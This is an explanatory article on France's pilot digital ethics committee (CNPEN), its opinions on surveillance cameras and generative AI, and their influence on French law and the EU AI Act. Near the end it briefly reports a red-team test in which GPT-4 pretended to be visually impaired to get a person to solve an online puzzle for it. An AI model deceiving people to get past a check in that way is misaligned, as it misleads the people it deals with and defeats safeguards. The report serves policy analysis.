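# France's pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN): its place in French and European AI governance and its influence

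## The committee and the bodies around it, in France and abroad

The Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), or national pilot committee for digital ethics, was a French advisory body on the ethics of digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). It began work in December 2019. In May 2024 a government decree replaced it with a permanent committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). The CNPEN's members, all volunteers, wrote and adopted nine opinions (*avis*) on subjects ranging from contact-tracing apps to the names on old scientific papers. These opinions were published and contained analysis and non-binding recommendations.

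The CNPEN was meant to do for computing what the CCNE, France's national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, did for medicine. France was the first country to set up such a committee, in 1983. The CNPEN's achievements are hard to judge because it had no powers and could only have an effect through other people's decisions, and because several other French bodies were advising the same ministers on the same technology. Some of those bodies could also impose fines or annul decrees.

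### Origins

The idea of an ethics body for computing came from the CNRS, France's national research centre, and Inria, its institute for computer science. In 2010 they ran parallel studies, and both concluded that computing needed a body inspired by the CCNE, the ethics committee for the life sciences. They shared a commission, the CERNA, which started in 2012 and dealt with the ethics of digital research. Max Dauchet, who chaired the CERNA for six years, recounts this history in the CNPEN's own book, *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier. He writes that the CERNA copied its mission from the CCNE and at first struggled to produce opinions, because the subjects were hard to define and few people were interested. Many of its members later joined the CNPEN.

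A 2018 report to the government on AI strategy by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, recommended a digital ethics committee modelled on the CCNE. That September the CCNE offered to help build one. The Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, later asked the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, to start a pilot, in a letter that the CNPEN's *Ethical issues regarding "autonomous vehicles"* dates to 15 July 2019. The committee first met on 4 December.

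In his letter, Philippe asked for contributions on the ethical issues of digital technology, work on public awareness and training, and help making the committee permanent. He also set the first three subjects: chatbots, the "autonomous vehicle", and AI in medical diagnosis. According to the founding press release, reprinted in the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), the committee was to give Delfraissy a review of its activities in early 2021, and the CCNE would then make recommendations on a possible permanent body.

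Covid-19 disrupted that timetable. During the first lockdown the committee took up the digital side of the epidemic on its own initiative, and by July 2020 it had published three bulletins, on subjects including disinformation and telemedicine. The pilot lasted four and a half years. Claude Kirchner, the Inria computer scientist who directed the committee, recalls in the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité* for 2023 and 2024 that it should have lasted 18 months.

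### Members and working method

The first membership list has 27 names; the later activity report counts 26. Computer scientists formed the largest group, but the CNPEN's page of members' profiles shows a wide spread:

- Valéria Faure-Muntian was a sitting member of parliament.
- Gwendal Le Grand had been deputy secretary general of the CNIL, the data protection authority.
- Jérôme Perrin was scientific director of the Renault group, and Tristan Nitot had run the search engine Qwant.
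- Caroline Martin was a retired judge of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.
- The law professors included Theodore Christakis and Célia Zolynski.

Five members, including Kirchner and Delfraissy, also sat on the CCNE at some point. Most members held several such posts, which makes the committee's influence harder to trace. An official who consulted one of them may have done so because they were a professor or company director, not because they sat on the committee.

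A minister or another institution could formally refer a question to the committee (a *saisine*), or the committee could take one up on its own initiative. According to the CNPEN (2022), two or three rapporteurs then led a working group, which could include outsiders, in drafting the text. Working groups interviewed experts and sometimes opened a public consultation; the consultation on chatbots took contributions from July to the end of October 2020. The full committee met monthly to debate the drafts in progress and voted on the finished text. The vote on its last opinion was unanimous.

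The CNPEN worked with few resources. It had two offices in the CCNE's building in Paris, help from the CCNE's staff, and a share of the CCNE's budget. Its first full-time drafter arrived in late September 2022, nearly three years after the committee's first meeting.

No minister, regulator or member of parliament had to follow the committee's opinions or even reply to them. Kirchner (2020), in *The French National Committee for Digital Ethics*, accepted this from the outset. He wrote that politicians make law independently, that the role of ethics is to give them analyses of the values at stake, and that ethics and law may reach opposite views.

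### The nine opinions

| No. | Subject | Adopted | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital tools for leaving lockdown | May 2020 | Health and digital ministers |
| 2 | "Autonomous vehicles" | Between mid-2020 and late 2021 | Prime Minister |
| 3 | Chatbots | Late 2021 | Prime Minister |
| 4 | AI in medical diagnosis (joint with the CCNE) | 24 November 2022 | Prime Minister |
| 5 | Health data platforms (joint with the CCNE) | 28 February 2023 | Both committees |
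| 6 | Retroactive name changes in scientific documents | 26 June 2023 | Inria |
| 7 | Generative AI | 30 June 2023 | Digital minister |
| 8 | Facial, postural and behavioural recognition | 20 November 2023 | The committee |
| 9 | Metaverses | 29 February 2024 | The committee |

The committee's collection of its 2020 texts presents the lockdown opinion as an unnumbered reply to ministers. The opinion comes first here because it is the only text in the collection that the committee calls an *avis*.

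Five of the CNPEN's nine opinions answered requests from the government. Opinion 9, *Metaverses* (2024), explains that the committee took up virtual worlds on its own initiative after another report, *Enlightenment in the digital age*, recommended referring the subject to it.

The committee issued its opinions at an uneven pace. The Prime Minister asked about medical diagnosis in July 2019 and waited more than three years for the answer. After Opinion 3, the committee issued no opinions for about a year, then six in about fifteen months. Kirchner attributes the faster pace to the end of the pandemic and an established routine. A full-time drafter, who arrived two months before Opinion 4, may also have helped.

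The committee could also publish an opinion some time after adopting it. Opinion 4 came out only in 2023, and the CNPEN (2024) issued its press release on Opinion 9 on 3 April, five weeks after the vote. The later date usually matters more for judging whether an opinion changed a decision.

### Neighbouring bodies in France

The CNIL had the most direct power. It is an independent regulator that can investigate and fine companies and public bodies, and some projects cannot start without its permission. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), the Conseil d'État's long study of AI in public services, gives research on health data as an example. According to the same study, French law also gives the CNIL the task of reflecting on the ethics of data processing, so the CNPEN shared the field of digital ethics from the day it opened. The CNPEN's founding press release named the CNIL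 first among the organisations it would work with, but set out no procedure for doing so. The links on record are personal ones, through Le Grand's career at the CNIL and Zolynski's seat on its committee for long-term questions.

The Conseil d'État gives binding judgments, advises the government on bills and writes policy studies. Critics of the Health Data Hub, a state platform that opens health data to researchers, objected that hosting by a Microsoft subsidiary might expose the data to American surveillance. In October 2020 an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État declined to suspend the platform, but asked it to keep strengthening its safeguards with Microsoft under the CNIL's supervision. More than two years later, the CNPEN and the CCNE addressed health data platforms in Opinion 5, but unlike the court they could only make recommendations.

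The CCNE is itself purely advisory, and Delfraissy writes in its activity report that public decision-makers may follow its opinions or not. But since 2011 the law has required the CCNE to organise public debates before any revision of France's bioethics legislation, which regularly brings its opinions before parliament. Delfraissy attributes much of their effect to this, and cites the opinion on opening assisted reproduction to female couples and single women. The CNPEN's mandate gave it no comparable place in the legislative calendar. The two committees worked closely together. For Opinions 4 and 5, they formed joint working groups with one rapporteur from each committee, and each full committee then voted separately.

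The government's advisory council on AI and digital policy, now the CIANum, was then called the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum). In a parliamentary hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, the chair described it as an independent consultative commission created in 2011, with seventeen members appointed by the Prime Minister for two years, plus four members of parliament. Like the CNPEN, it had no decision-making power. Gilles Dowek, an Inria researcher, belonged to both bodies, and four other CNPEN members had previously sat on the CNNum. The CNPEN listed the council as a partner, but its activity report for 2023 and 2024 names no joint text.

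Cooperation with the education ministry's ethics committee on educational data is better documented. The CNPEN appended one of that committee's opinions to its Opinion 9 and, following the committee's advice, recommended that before virtual worlds spread in schools, researchers should establish how they affect the way children form their identity. Cerisier (2024), in *L'éthique du numérique dans la formation et la recherche*, lists a 2023 opinion of the education committee, on pupils whom virtual reality makes sick, as joint with "the CCNE". The CCNE's list of opinions for that year doesn't include it, so he may well mean the CNPEN.

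France's national coordinator for AI oversees the AI strategy that the government launched in 2018. The coordinator can bring ministries together but has no regulatory power. The CNPEN was formally part of that strategy, yet neither of the CNPEN's published lists of partners includes the coordinator. The committee's closest recorded tie to a government programme was on driverless cars, where its working group liaised with Anne-Marie Idrac, who was in charge of the government's strategy for automated vehicles.

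### Two reports on AI policy

The Conseil d'État adopted its study in March 2022 and published it that August. The European Union was then negotiating the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, and the draft required each member state to name a supervisory authority. The Conseil d'État proposed giving the job to the CNIL, which would coordinate the regulators of particular sectors, rather than to a new authority. A new authority would cost more, it argued, and many organisations would have to answer to both it and the CNIL, since so many AI systems process personal data. The two regulators might interpret overlapping rules differently or punish the same conduct twice.

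The proposal depended on the CNIL getting far more staff (it had gained only 25 posts in 2022) and a board with AI specialists and more people from the world of innovation. The CNIL would also have to put more effort into advice and less into penalties.

The Conseil d'État thought it artificial to treat ethics separately from law, but doubted that the new regulator had the resources to run a permanent ethical debate. It therefore called it essential that the regulator draw on the work of the CCNE and its pilot committee, whose opinions it described as "extrêmement riches". It suggested a panel inside the regulator, independent of its board, to discuss the opinions and connect them to the way the regulator applied the law. The panel would include a member of the digital ethics committee alongside unions, associations and users. The committee's opinions lacked a fixed route into a body with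 powers, and the panel would have provided one.

The praise needs some discounting. The opinions that the study praises include one on facial recognition, which the CNPEN did not adopt until November 2023, twenty months later. The committee was already working on the question, and its book of February 2022 includes a text on it, so the Conseil d'État was probably crediting work in progress. The study's list of hearings includes at least five CNPEN members (Kirchner, Dowek, Zolynski, the roboticist Raja Chatila and the health executive David Gruson), but all appear under other affiliations, such as Inria for Kirchner. The national AI coordinator, by contrast, sat in the working group that prepared the study. The Conseil d'État's *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), which summarised the findings for the press, mentioned the new role for the CNIL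 but not the ethics committee.

Two years later, a government-appointed commission on AI drew up a plan that dealt mostly with money and computing power. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) proposes €5 billion of public investment a year over five years. Its six main lines of action include a €10 billion investment fund, continuing public debates on AI and a World AI Organization. They also include a modernised mandate and board for the CNIL, an idea close to the Conseil d'État's. None of the six mentions the CNPEN, which had published its opinion on generative AI the summer before. This is weak evidence about the committee's influence on the plan, because headline recommendations seldom credit anyone, but it does mean that they give the committee no visible role in what the state should do next.

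### Contacts abroad

The CNPEN had a working group on European and international relations from its first months. The group first produced a reply to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the AI Act. The reply covered the Commission's sections on research, trust, and safety and liability. It is the most substantial text to come out of the committee's foreign contacts.

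The CNPEN's recorded contact with other national ethics councils consists of meetings. The councils of EU countries gather in the NEC Forum. At the forum's Brussels session on 16 and 17 May 2024, the CNPEN took part in a round table on how Europe organises its work on digital ethics. The decree creating the CNPEN's successor appeared a week later. Kirchner attended the next session, in Greece that December, as honorary director of the CNPEN, which no longer existed by then. The CNPEN also helped to organise a yearly forum on ethics in digital research, which met in Paris, Porto and Budapest between 2022 and 2024.

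The committee was linked to UNESCO through its deputy director, Catherine Tessier, who belonged to the expert group that prepared UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Chatila likewise sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. The CCNE's activity report counts such memberships as participation by the committee "through its members". That is generous, because members of such groups are chosen as individuals, and neither membership led to a joint text.

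There is even less evidence of ties with Québec. The same report mentions relations with digital ethics committees in Québec and Japan without naming the committees. The only dated event is a conference in Paris on 19 November 2024, six months after the CNPEN ceased to exist. Kirchner credits the conference with deepening contacts with Québec and the European Commission. The report's chapter on the CNPEN names no meeting or joint text with the Council of Europe or the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. The chapter covers only 2023 and 2024, so earlier exchanges may have taken place.

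### Four questions for judging influence

A law may resemble an earlier opinion because the opinion shaped it or because both grew out of the same debate. The same four questions help to tell these cases apart for camera surveillance, generative AI and the committee's own future.

1. **Did the opinion come before the decision?** Advice that appears after a vote cannot have moved it, though it may still affect a later decree or the guidance that follows.
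2. **Did the decision-maker cite the opinion or hear the committee?** A citation is the firmest sign of use. A hearing counts for less if the member spoke for a university or a company.
3. **Is the recommendation in the final text?** Strength matters here as well as wording. A committee that asks for a legal duty and gets a line of encouragement has not got what it asked for.
4. **Had others already proposed it?** If the CNIL or the European Parliament had made the same proposal earlier, the committee may have added weight to the idea, but it did not supply it.

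## Automated camera analysis, the CNIL and the Olympic Games law

By early 2022, French towns and transport operators were connecting surveillance cameras to software that could detect an abandoned bag or a suspicious movement. French law had no specific rules for this. The CNIL drafted a position on which uses were legal and invited the public to comment. The CNPEN replied two years before the Paris Olympic Games, where the state planned to use such software.

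### The comments of March 2022

In comments dated 18 March, the CNPEN (2022) went through the CNIL's draft paragraph by paragraph, starting with the title, which called the cameras "intelligent" or "augmented". The committee argued that a camera only captures images. Separate software analyses them, and a human operator usually interprets the result, so if anything is augmented, it is the operator's ability. The committee proposed *système d'analyse automatisée de vidéo* (SAAV), or automated video analysis system, instead. It was also wary of *vidéoprotection*, a common French term for video surveillance, because the word implies that the cameras protect people.

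Much of the text concerns wording, including a complaint that *intrusivité* is not a French word. But the committee also wanted the position to cover biometric recognition, which identifies people by physical or behavioural traits such as their face. The CNIL had excluded it, whereas the CNPEN saw biometric identification and other video analysis as a continuum. The committee noted that the draft itself blurred the distinction by giving the example of emotion detection, which requires software that can analyse faces.

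The committee also asked the CNIL to:

- define personal data, sensitive data and public space;
- explain who would install the systems, for what use and under whose control;
- make clear whether the cameras also recorded sound;
- give a source for the claim that automation saves on operators' wages.

It said much less about the part of the draft that set legal conditions. It called this part important but chose to make eight general remarks rather than discuss the proposed measures in detail. One was that the problem of consent needed broader thought, since it arises throughout digital ethics.

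The CNIL kept the term "augmented" in its final position, published in July 2022, and used it again in the title of its 2024 guidance. The position continued to exclude biometric recognition, according to the summary *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*. It also excluded sound detection, which answered one of the committee's questions, although the draft may already have excluded it. On who would use the systems and why, the CNIL called for case-by-case assessment of the place, the purpose and the people exposed. This comes closest to what the CNPEN had asked for, but the draft already graded risks in a similar way.

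The CNIL concluded that most uses needed a law or regulation to authorise them. The CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) explains that EU data protection law generally gives people a right to object to the processing of their data, but a street camera films everyone who passes and cannot skip those who have objected. An operator that cannot offer a workable way to object therefore needs a legal text that sets the right aside and adds safeguards. For police uses, such as a town using its street cameras to detect illegal rubbish dumping, only parliament can provide that text.

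The rules are less strict for statistical uses. A metro operator may count passengers and direct them to emptier carriages, as long as the results are anonymous and nobody uses them for an immediate operational decision. The CNPEN's comments did not discuss any of this legal reasoning in depth.

### The Olympic Games law

In May 2022, two months before the CNIL's final position, the senators Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain (2022) proposed a law in *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public* to allow trials of AI analysis on existing surveillance cameras, without biometric data. They thought this urgent because the Games would need it. They proposed a separate three-year trial law for biometric recognition, with public evaluations by a committee of scientists and ethics specialists. They also wanted four permanent bans, including one on emotion analysis outside health and research.

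In the summary of their report, the senators recommend seven earlier texts, including work by the CNIL, the Council of Europe and the national human rights commission. None is by the CNPEN, which is unsurprising because the committee had not yet adopted an opinion on the subject. There is therefore no visible sign that the committee influenced the senators' plan.

The government's Olympic bill followed in December 2022. The CNIL had given its opinion on the bill on 8 December. According to Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023), a page on a government information site, the CNIL welcomed the fact that the bill took account of its earlier warnings about these cameras. It also wanted a broader update of the rules on filming public places. Parliament passed the law in spring 2023, and the President signed it on 19 May. The law allowed trials at sports, recreational and cultural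 events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The main safeguards were these:

- **A closed list of events.** A decree in August 2023 named eight: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the flow of traffic, entry into a restricted area, a person on the ground, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fire.
- **No biometric data.** The law banned facial recognition and any automated link with other personal data files.
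- **Human decisions.** The software could only raise an alert. It could not by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution.
- **Local permission.** The prefect, the state's representative in each department, had to authorise each use for a limited time and area.
- **Oversight.** Operators had to send the CNIL a compliance commitment and an impact assessment before they started, and keep a register of what they did about each alert.
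- **An end date.** The trials had to stop on 31 March 2025. The bill had allowed them to run until 30 June, as Vie publique's *Contrôles de la CNIL sur les caméras augmentées* (2023) reported.

In a 2019 study, the Conseil d'État had already recommended that authorities running such trials define their hypotheses and objectives, set a deadline, collect data for comparison and fix the criteria for success in advance. It also warned that authorities sometimes run trials of reforms they have already decided to adopt, to make them easier to accept.

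Opposition members of parliament challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect. They argued that the software could discriminate and offended human dignity by having algorithms analyse images without human intervention. The Council rejected these arguments on 17 May 2023, noting the ban on facial recognition and the other safeguards.

The Paris police ran the first real-life test at a Depeche Mode concert on 5 March 2024, with the CNIL present. The CNIL's public guide to the trials, *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, states that the law excluded facial recognition "as requested by the CNIL". That claim is plausible, but even the CNIL cannot take sole credit for this safeguard, because the senators had proposed trials without biometric data seven months before its opinion on the bill.

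In January 2025, an evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a former senior member of the Conseil d'État, reported that the software's performance varied widely with the operator, the placement of the cameras and the type of event. It detected people entering restricted areas fairly well, but detected abandoned objects and crowd movements poorly. Parliament nevertheless voted to extend the trials. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds, because it had too little to do with the transport security bill that contained it. The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed a new extension to the end of 2027.

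### Opinion 8

The CNPEN had told the CNIL in its comments that it was starting its own study of these technologies. It unanimously adopted the resulting opinion, *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies*, on 20 November 2023, six months after the Olympic law. There the committee could treat facial recognition and other automated analysis together, as it had wanted the CNIL to do.

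The committee distinguished three things that recognition software can do:

- **Authentication** checks that people are who they claim to be, for example by comparing a traveller's face with a passport photo.
- **Identification** searches for one person among many, such as a face from street footage in a database.
- **Categorisation** sorts people by a criterion such as age, behaviour or emotion.

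It added that software can track someone across a series of images, by their clothes for instance, without knowing who they are. The ban on facial recognition in the Olympic trials therefore does not by itself rule out tracking an individual.

Many of the 19 recommendations rest on another distinction, between purpose and usefulness. A purpose is what the operator wants to achieve. Usefulness is a benefit that others can verify. The committee asked operators and legislators to state every purpose, map the risks to people's rights, show by experiment that the system helps, and compare it with simpler options. At the Tokyo Games, for example, the organisers had used facial recognition to admit athletes and staff, and the committee doubted that it was more useful than a magnetic card.

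The committee's most specific advice on trials was that each should have an independent audit and a written protocol stating its assumptions, method, place and duration, and that no one should call an operational deployment "experimental" unless it has a clearly defined scientific or legal framework. The committee also said that a system's results should serve only as clues, never as evidence, and that a human should always make the final decision. It warned that operators can defer too readily to the machine, and that a system chosen for its speed may leave no time for real supervision.

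In its press release of 29 January 2024, the CNPEN (2024) stressed that it sought neither to condemn nor to glorify these technologies. In its opinion, the committee was firmest about software that claims to detect sensitive traits, such as sexual orientation or political opinions, and about emotion recognition, especially in recruitment and legal proceedings. It called both uses "inherently problematic". The committee saw no evidence that people's faces or behaviour reveal their sexual orientation or their religious or political views.

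### Comparison with the AI Act

The AI Act also treats identification as more dangerous than authentication. It bans police from using live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police generally need prior approval from a court or independent authority, and national law must allow the practice. The Act classes identification from recorded footage as high-risk and imposes strict duties on its use. Simple authentication is exempt from these rules.

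The Act is stricter than the CNPEN's opinion in some respects and more lenient in others on the two uses that the committee singled out. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, including in most police work, it allows emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The committee had been equally worried about recruitment and legal proceedings, but the bans closely match only its concern about recruitment.

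These bans do not cover software that only flags a fallen person or an abandoned bag, as in the Olympic trials. The CNPEN's requests for proof of usefulness and a proper trial protocol also apply to such software, so on this point the committee's advice covers more than the Act's biometric rules.

The committee's opinion came too late to shape either the French law or the European bans. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, 18 days after the committee adopted the opinion but seven weeks before publication. There is clearer evidence that the draft Act influenced the committee, which based its list of the parties involved in recognition systems on the draft's terminology.

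### The four questions applied

| Question | March 2022 comments and the CNIL's position | Opinion 8 and the Olympic law | Opinion 8 and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the advice come first? | Yes, by four months | No, it came six months later | Adopted 18 days before the deal, published afterwards |
| Did the decision-maker cite or hear the committee? | It received written comments in a public consultation | It could not have cited the opinion | The Act does not cite it |
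| Is the advice in the final text? | The main requests are not | Human control and limited purposes are, but they came first | Partly, sometimes as a ban |
| Had others proposed it? | Companies raised some of the same points | Yes, senators and the CNIL | Yes, including the European Parliament |

Only the March 2022 comments, among these texts, could have changed a decision directly. The committee submitted them through the same consultation as industry. IDEMIA (2022), a French biometrics company, also regretted that the draft left out facial recognition. ACN (2022), a trade association for digital security companies, likewise asked for the source of the claim about staff savings, and Quantaflow (2023) found the draft's use of "augmented" ambiguous. The CNIL therefore had several reasons to reconsider these points, but it kept the draft's title and scope.

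The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already restricted live identification by police. In June 2023, five months before the CNPEN adopted Opinion 8, the European Parliament called for bans on emotion recognition at work, in education, in policing and at borders. Its position was stricter than the final Act.

Opinion 8 appeared five weeks before the first Olympic test, so it could still have affected how operators ran the trials or how parliament judged them. Its advice on protocols and audits suited both purposes well. But operators already had a law and a decree to follow, and nothing required them to read the opinion.

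### Legitimacy and limits

Some opponents reject automated camera analysis altogether. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023) sent members of parliament a note warning of the technology's grave consequences for democracy. *Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion by the national human rights commission (CNCDH), describes the Olympic trials as part of a longer effort to extend surveillance everywhere, which began when France legalised cameras in public places in 1995. If they are right, advice on how to test the software properly can do harm, because it makes deployment look careful and shifts the debate from whether to use the software to how to use it.

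Opinion 8 gives this criticism some support. The committee repeated the Conseil d'État's warning about trials that serve to reassure the public, but its account of the Olympic law mostly listed the safeguards and did not say whether the warning applied to this trial. The law's opponents had used the phrase "non-human authority", which the committee called nonsense because people and institutions remain responsible for any computer system. This was a fair point about responsibility, but it did not answer the opponents' worry about mass analysis of public images. The committee was more even-handed elsewhere, observing that "video protection" is a more reassuring term than "video surveillance".

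Advice can also narrow what the state may do. By insisting on a specific law, the CNIL ruled out police uses that parliament had not debated, and the law that followed permitted only eight kinds of detection. The CNIL could also enforce its reading of the law, and when it took action over camera software in December 2024, it referred back to its 2022 position (CNIL, 2024). Opinion 8 could have a similar effect if a city or ministry accepted its requirement that a system be proven useful, since one that performed no better than a guard or a magnetic card would fail. But the CNPEN could not require anyone to make that comparison.

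## The generative AI opinion and the EU AI Act

The CNPEN had its best chance to influence a law in the summer of 2023. That June it adopted Opinion 7, on generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code), while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) states that the committee wanted to contribute to the legislative debate. Several of its recommendations resemble parts of the final Act, but most of these ideas were already circulating. The French government soon argued for nearly the opposite of the most important recommendation.

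### The Act's risk levels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for:

- The Act would ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring by governments.
- High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people who want a loan, would be legal under strict duties.
- Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, would mainly have to be open about what they are.
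- Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, would face no new duties.

Companies would generally declare that they complied, instead of asking a regulator for permission first.

This scheme didn't suit large language models, because the same model can write a poem or advise a doctor. In late 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added a category for "general-purpose" AI systems. ChatGPT came out at about the same time. In June 2023 the European Parliament added another category for foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. It proposed specific duties for the companies that supply them.

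When the CNPEN adopted its opinion two weeks later, the Council, the Parliament and the Commission had already set their opening positions but still had to agree on a single text. The committee could therefore affect the final compromise.

### Opinion 3 on chatbots

The committee had already studied machines that hold conversations. In Opinion 3, dated 15 September 2021, it recommended telling people clearly when they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the AI Act now requires this disclosure unless the fact is already obvious.

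The match is not evidence of influence, because the Commission's draft already contained the duty five months before the opinion. The Commission's expert group on AI had recommended the duty in 2019. Chatila sat on both the expert group and the CNPEN, so the CNPEN could easily have got the idea from the group.

Opinion 3 had a clearer effect on the committee's own later work. In Opinion 7, the CNPEN returned to how people project human qualities onto chatbots and distinguished three kinds of projection: users may believe that the machine knows things, that it has feelings, or that it is kind or caring. The committee warned that this happens even when users know they are talking to a program, so disclosure alone does not solve the problem. It asked suppliers to add filters that discourage such projection and to warn users about it (C7). The Act contains no general duty of this kind.

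### How the committee wrote Opinion 7

Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, made the referral on 20 February 2023, asking the committee to examine the ethics of designing and using these systems, their effects on society and the accompanying measures needed. Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum led the work. The committee adopted the text on 30 June and published it on 5 July. The press release issued with it, CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), called the speed of the work a record.

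The working group heard seven people. Three worked for the government: Guillaume Avrin, the national AI coordinator; Henri Verdier, the ambassador for digital issues; and Emmanuelle Legrand of the economy ministry. Two others came from Google, one from Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models, and one from GENCI, France's public supercomputing agency. The group heard nobody from OpenAI, although the opinion discusses ChatGPT at length. It also heard no representative of teachers or authors, although the committee made recommendations on education and copyright.

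The committee started from how language models work. A model learns statistical relations between fragments of text, called tokens, and uses these to predict the next token, without checking whether the result is true. The committee quoted a conversation in which LaMDA, a Google model, first answered that there was no evidence that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, and three questions later answered that he had brought back moon rocks. The committee argued that a machine cannot bear responsibility for such errors, so the people who design, supply and use it must.

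The opinion contains 22 recommendations, ten on design and research (C1 to C10, from the French *conception*) and twelve on governance (G1 to G12). In C2, the committee asks designers not to restrict their models more than the proven risks justify. It also favoured open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because outsiders can find their flaws and openness encourages competition. It recognised that people could misuse these models to spread disinformation, and wanted explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation before release (G6).

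### The recommendations and the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models" and regulates them at two levels. Suppliers must generally document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

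In May 2026 negotiators agreed on changes to the Act, known as the digital omnibus. The changes postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 and gave suppliers of existing generative systems a few more months to mark their output. They left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

| Recommendation | Final text | Timing and later changes | Had others raised it first? |
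|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for marketed foundation models and generative systems (G7) | No. Articles 51 to 55 set separate duties for models; under Article 6, a system's use largely decides whether it is high-risk | Model duties began in August 2025; those for listed high-risk uses move to December 2027 | Yes, the Council had considered it |
| Lighter duties for non-commercial open-source models (G7) | Partly. Article 53(2) lifts some documentation duties for open models without systemic risk | Began in August 2025 | Yes, open-source developers |
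| Mandatory watermarks (C6, G4) | Largely. Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks | Began in August 2026; existing systems have until 2 December 2026 | Partly. Parliament wanted disclosure, and researchers had proposed watermarks |
| Published adversarial tests (C8) | Partly. Article 55 requires tests for models with systemic risk, but not full publication | Began in August 2025 | Parliament had proposed testing with independent experts |
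| Shared responsibility (G8) | Largely. Articles 25, 26 and 53 divide duties between suppliers and users | The Commission withdrew a separate AI liability directive in 2025 | Yes, Parliament |
| EU guidance on data protection and the AI Act (G9) | Outside the Act. The European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 | The Board and the Commission announced joint guidelines in 2025 | Yes, EU data protection authorities had asked for clarity in 2021 |
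| Environmental reporting (G12) | Partly. Annex XI requires suppliers to document energy use, but not to publish it | Began in August 2025 | Yes, Parliament |

The committee went further than Parliament on high-risk status. Parliament's amendments put the rules for foundation models in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, but stated that this did not make the models themselves high-risk. Under G7, every foundation model on the market and every generative system would have been high-risk. The final Act rejects this approach. Generating text does not in itself make a system high-risk, though a general-purpose model can still form part of a high-risk system, for example if a company uses it to rank job applicants.

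The open-source rules only partly match G7. The committee wanted to exempt models published under a non-commercial licence, as long as their designers were transparent and evaluated them. But under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that forbids commercial use does not count as open source, so these models do not qualify for the Act's exemption. Designers of models that do qualify have no general duty to carry out the evaluation the committee wanted.

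The committee asked designers to study a model's unexpected behaviour before release, possibly with an independent "red team" that tries to make it fail, and to publish the results with the model. As an example, it cited a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would solve an online puzzle for it. The Act makes adversarial testing compulsory only for the most powerful models, and the results go mainly to regulators, so researchers and customers may never see them.

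The environmental recommendation shows that Parliament influenced the committee. The committee cited a Stanford comparison of ten foundation models to show how little suppliers disclosed about energy use. The Stanford researchers had based that comparison on the requirements in Parliament's draft.

On copyright, the Act is more demanding than the opinion. The committee asked for research and discussions between states on whether the law needed to change (G11), although Parliament had already proposed requiring a summary of copyrighted training material. The Act requires suppliers to summarise their training data and to respect authors' refusals to have their work used.

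### Watermarks

Of the opinion's recommendations, watermarking is the most likely to have influenced the EU AI Act. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token. A watermark slightly changes how the model chooses among them, so that the text contains a pattern that readers don't notice but software can detect. The committee wanted watermarks so that readers could know whether a person is responsible for a text.

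The committee said the watermark should be robust (hard to remove) and interoperable (detectable without depending on the settings of one company's model). It acknowledged that these aims are difficult to combine and that no watermark is certain to work, but still wanted the law to require one.

Article 50(2) uses the same two terms. It requires suppliers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The timing also fits, since Parliament's June text required suppliers to disclose that content came from AI, but the duty to add machine-readable marks was added in later negotiations.

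Even so, the committee was only one of several possible sources. Computer scientists had been proposing watermarks for language models since 2022, and Grinbaum had co-written a paper that year on the ethical case for them. In July 2023 leading American companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar tools. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on authenticating AI content. "Robust" and "interoperable" are also common engineering terms.

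The committee's English translation of Opinion 7 dates from July 2024, after the Act's adoption, so it could not have helped negotiators who did not read French. The opinion may have strengthened support for the idea, especially among French officials, but no known document connects it to the Act's wording.

### France's position in November 2023

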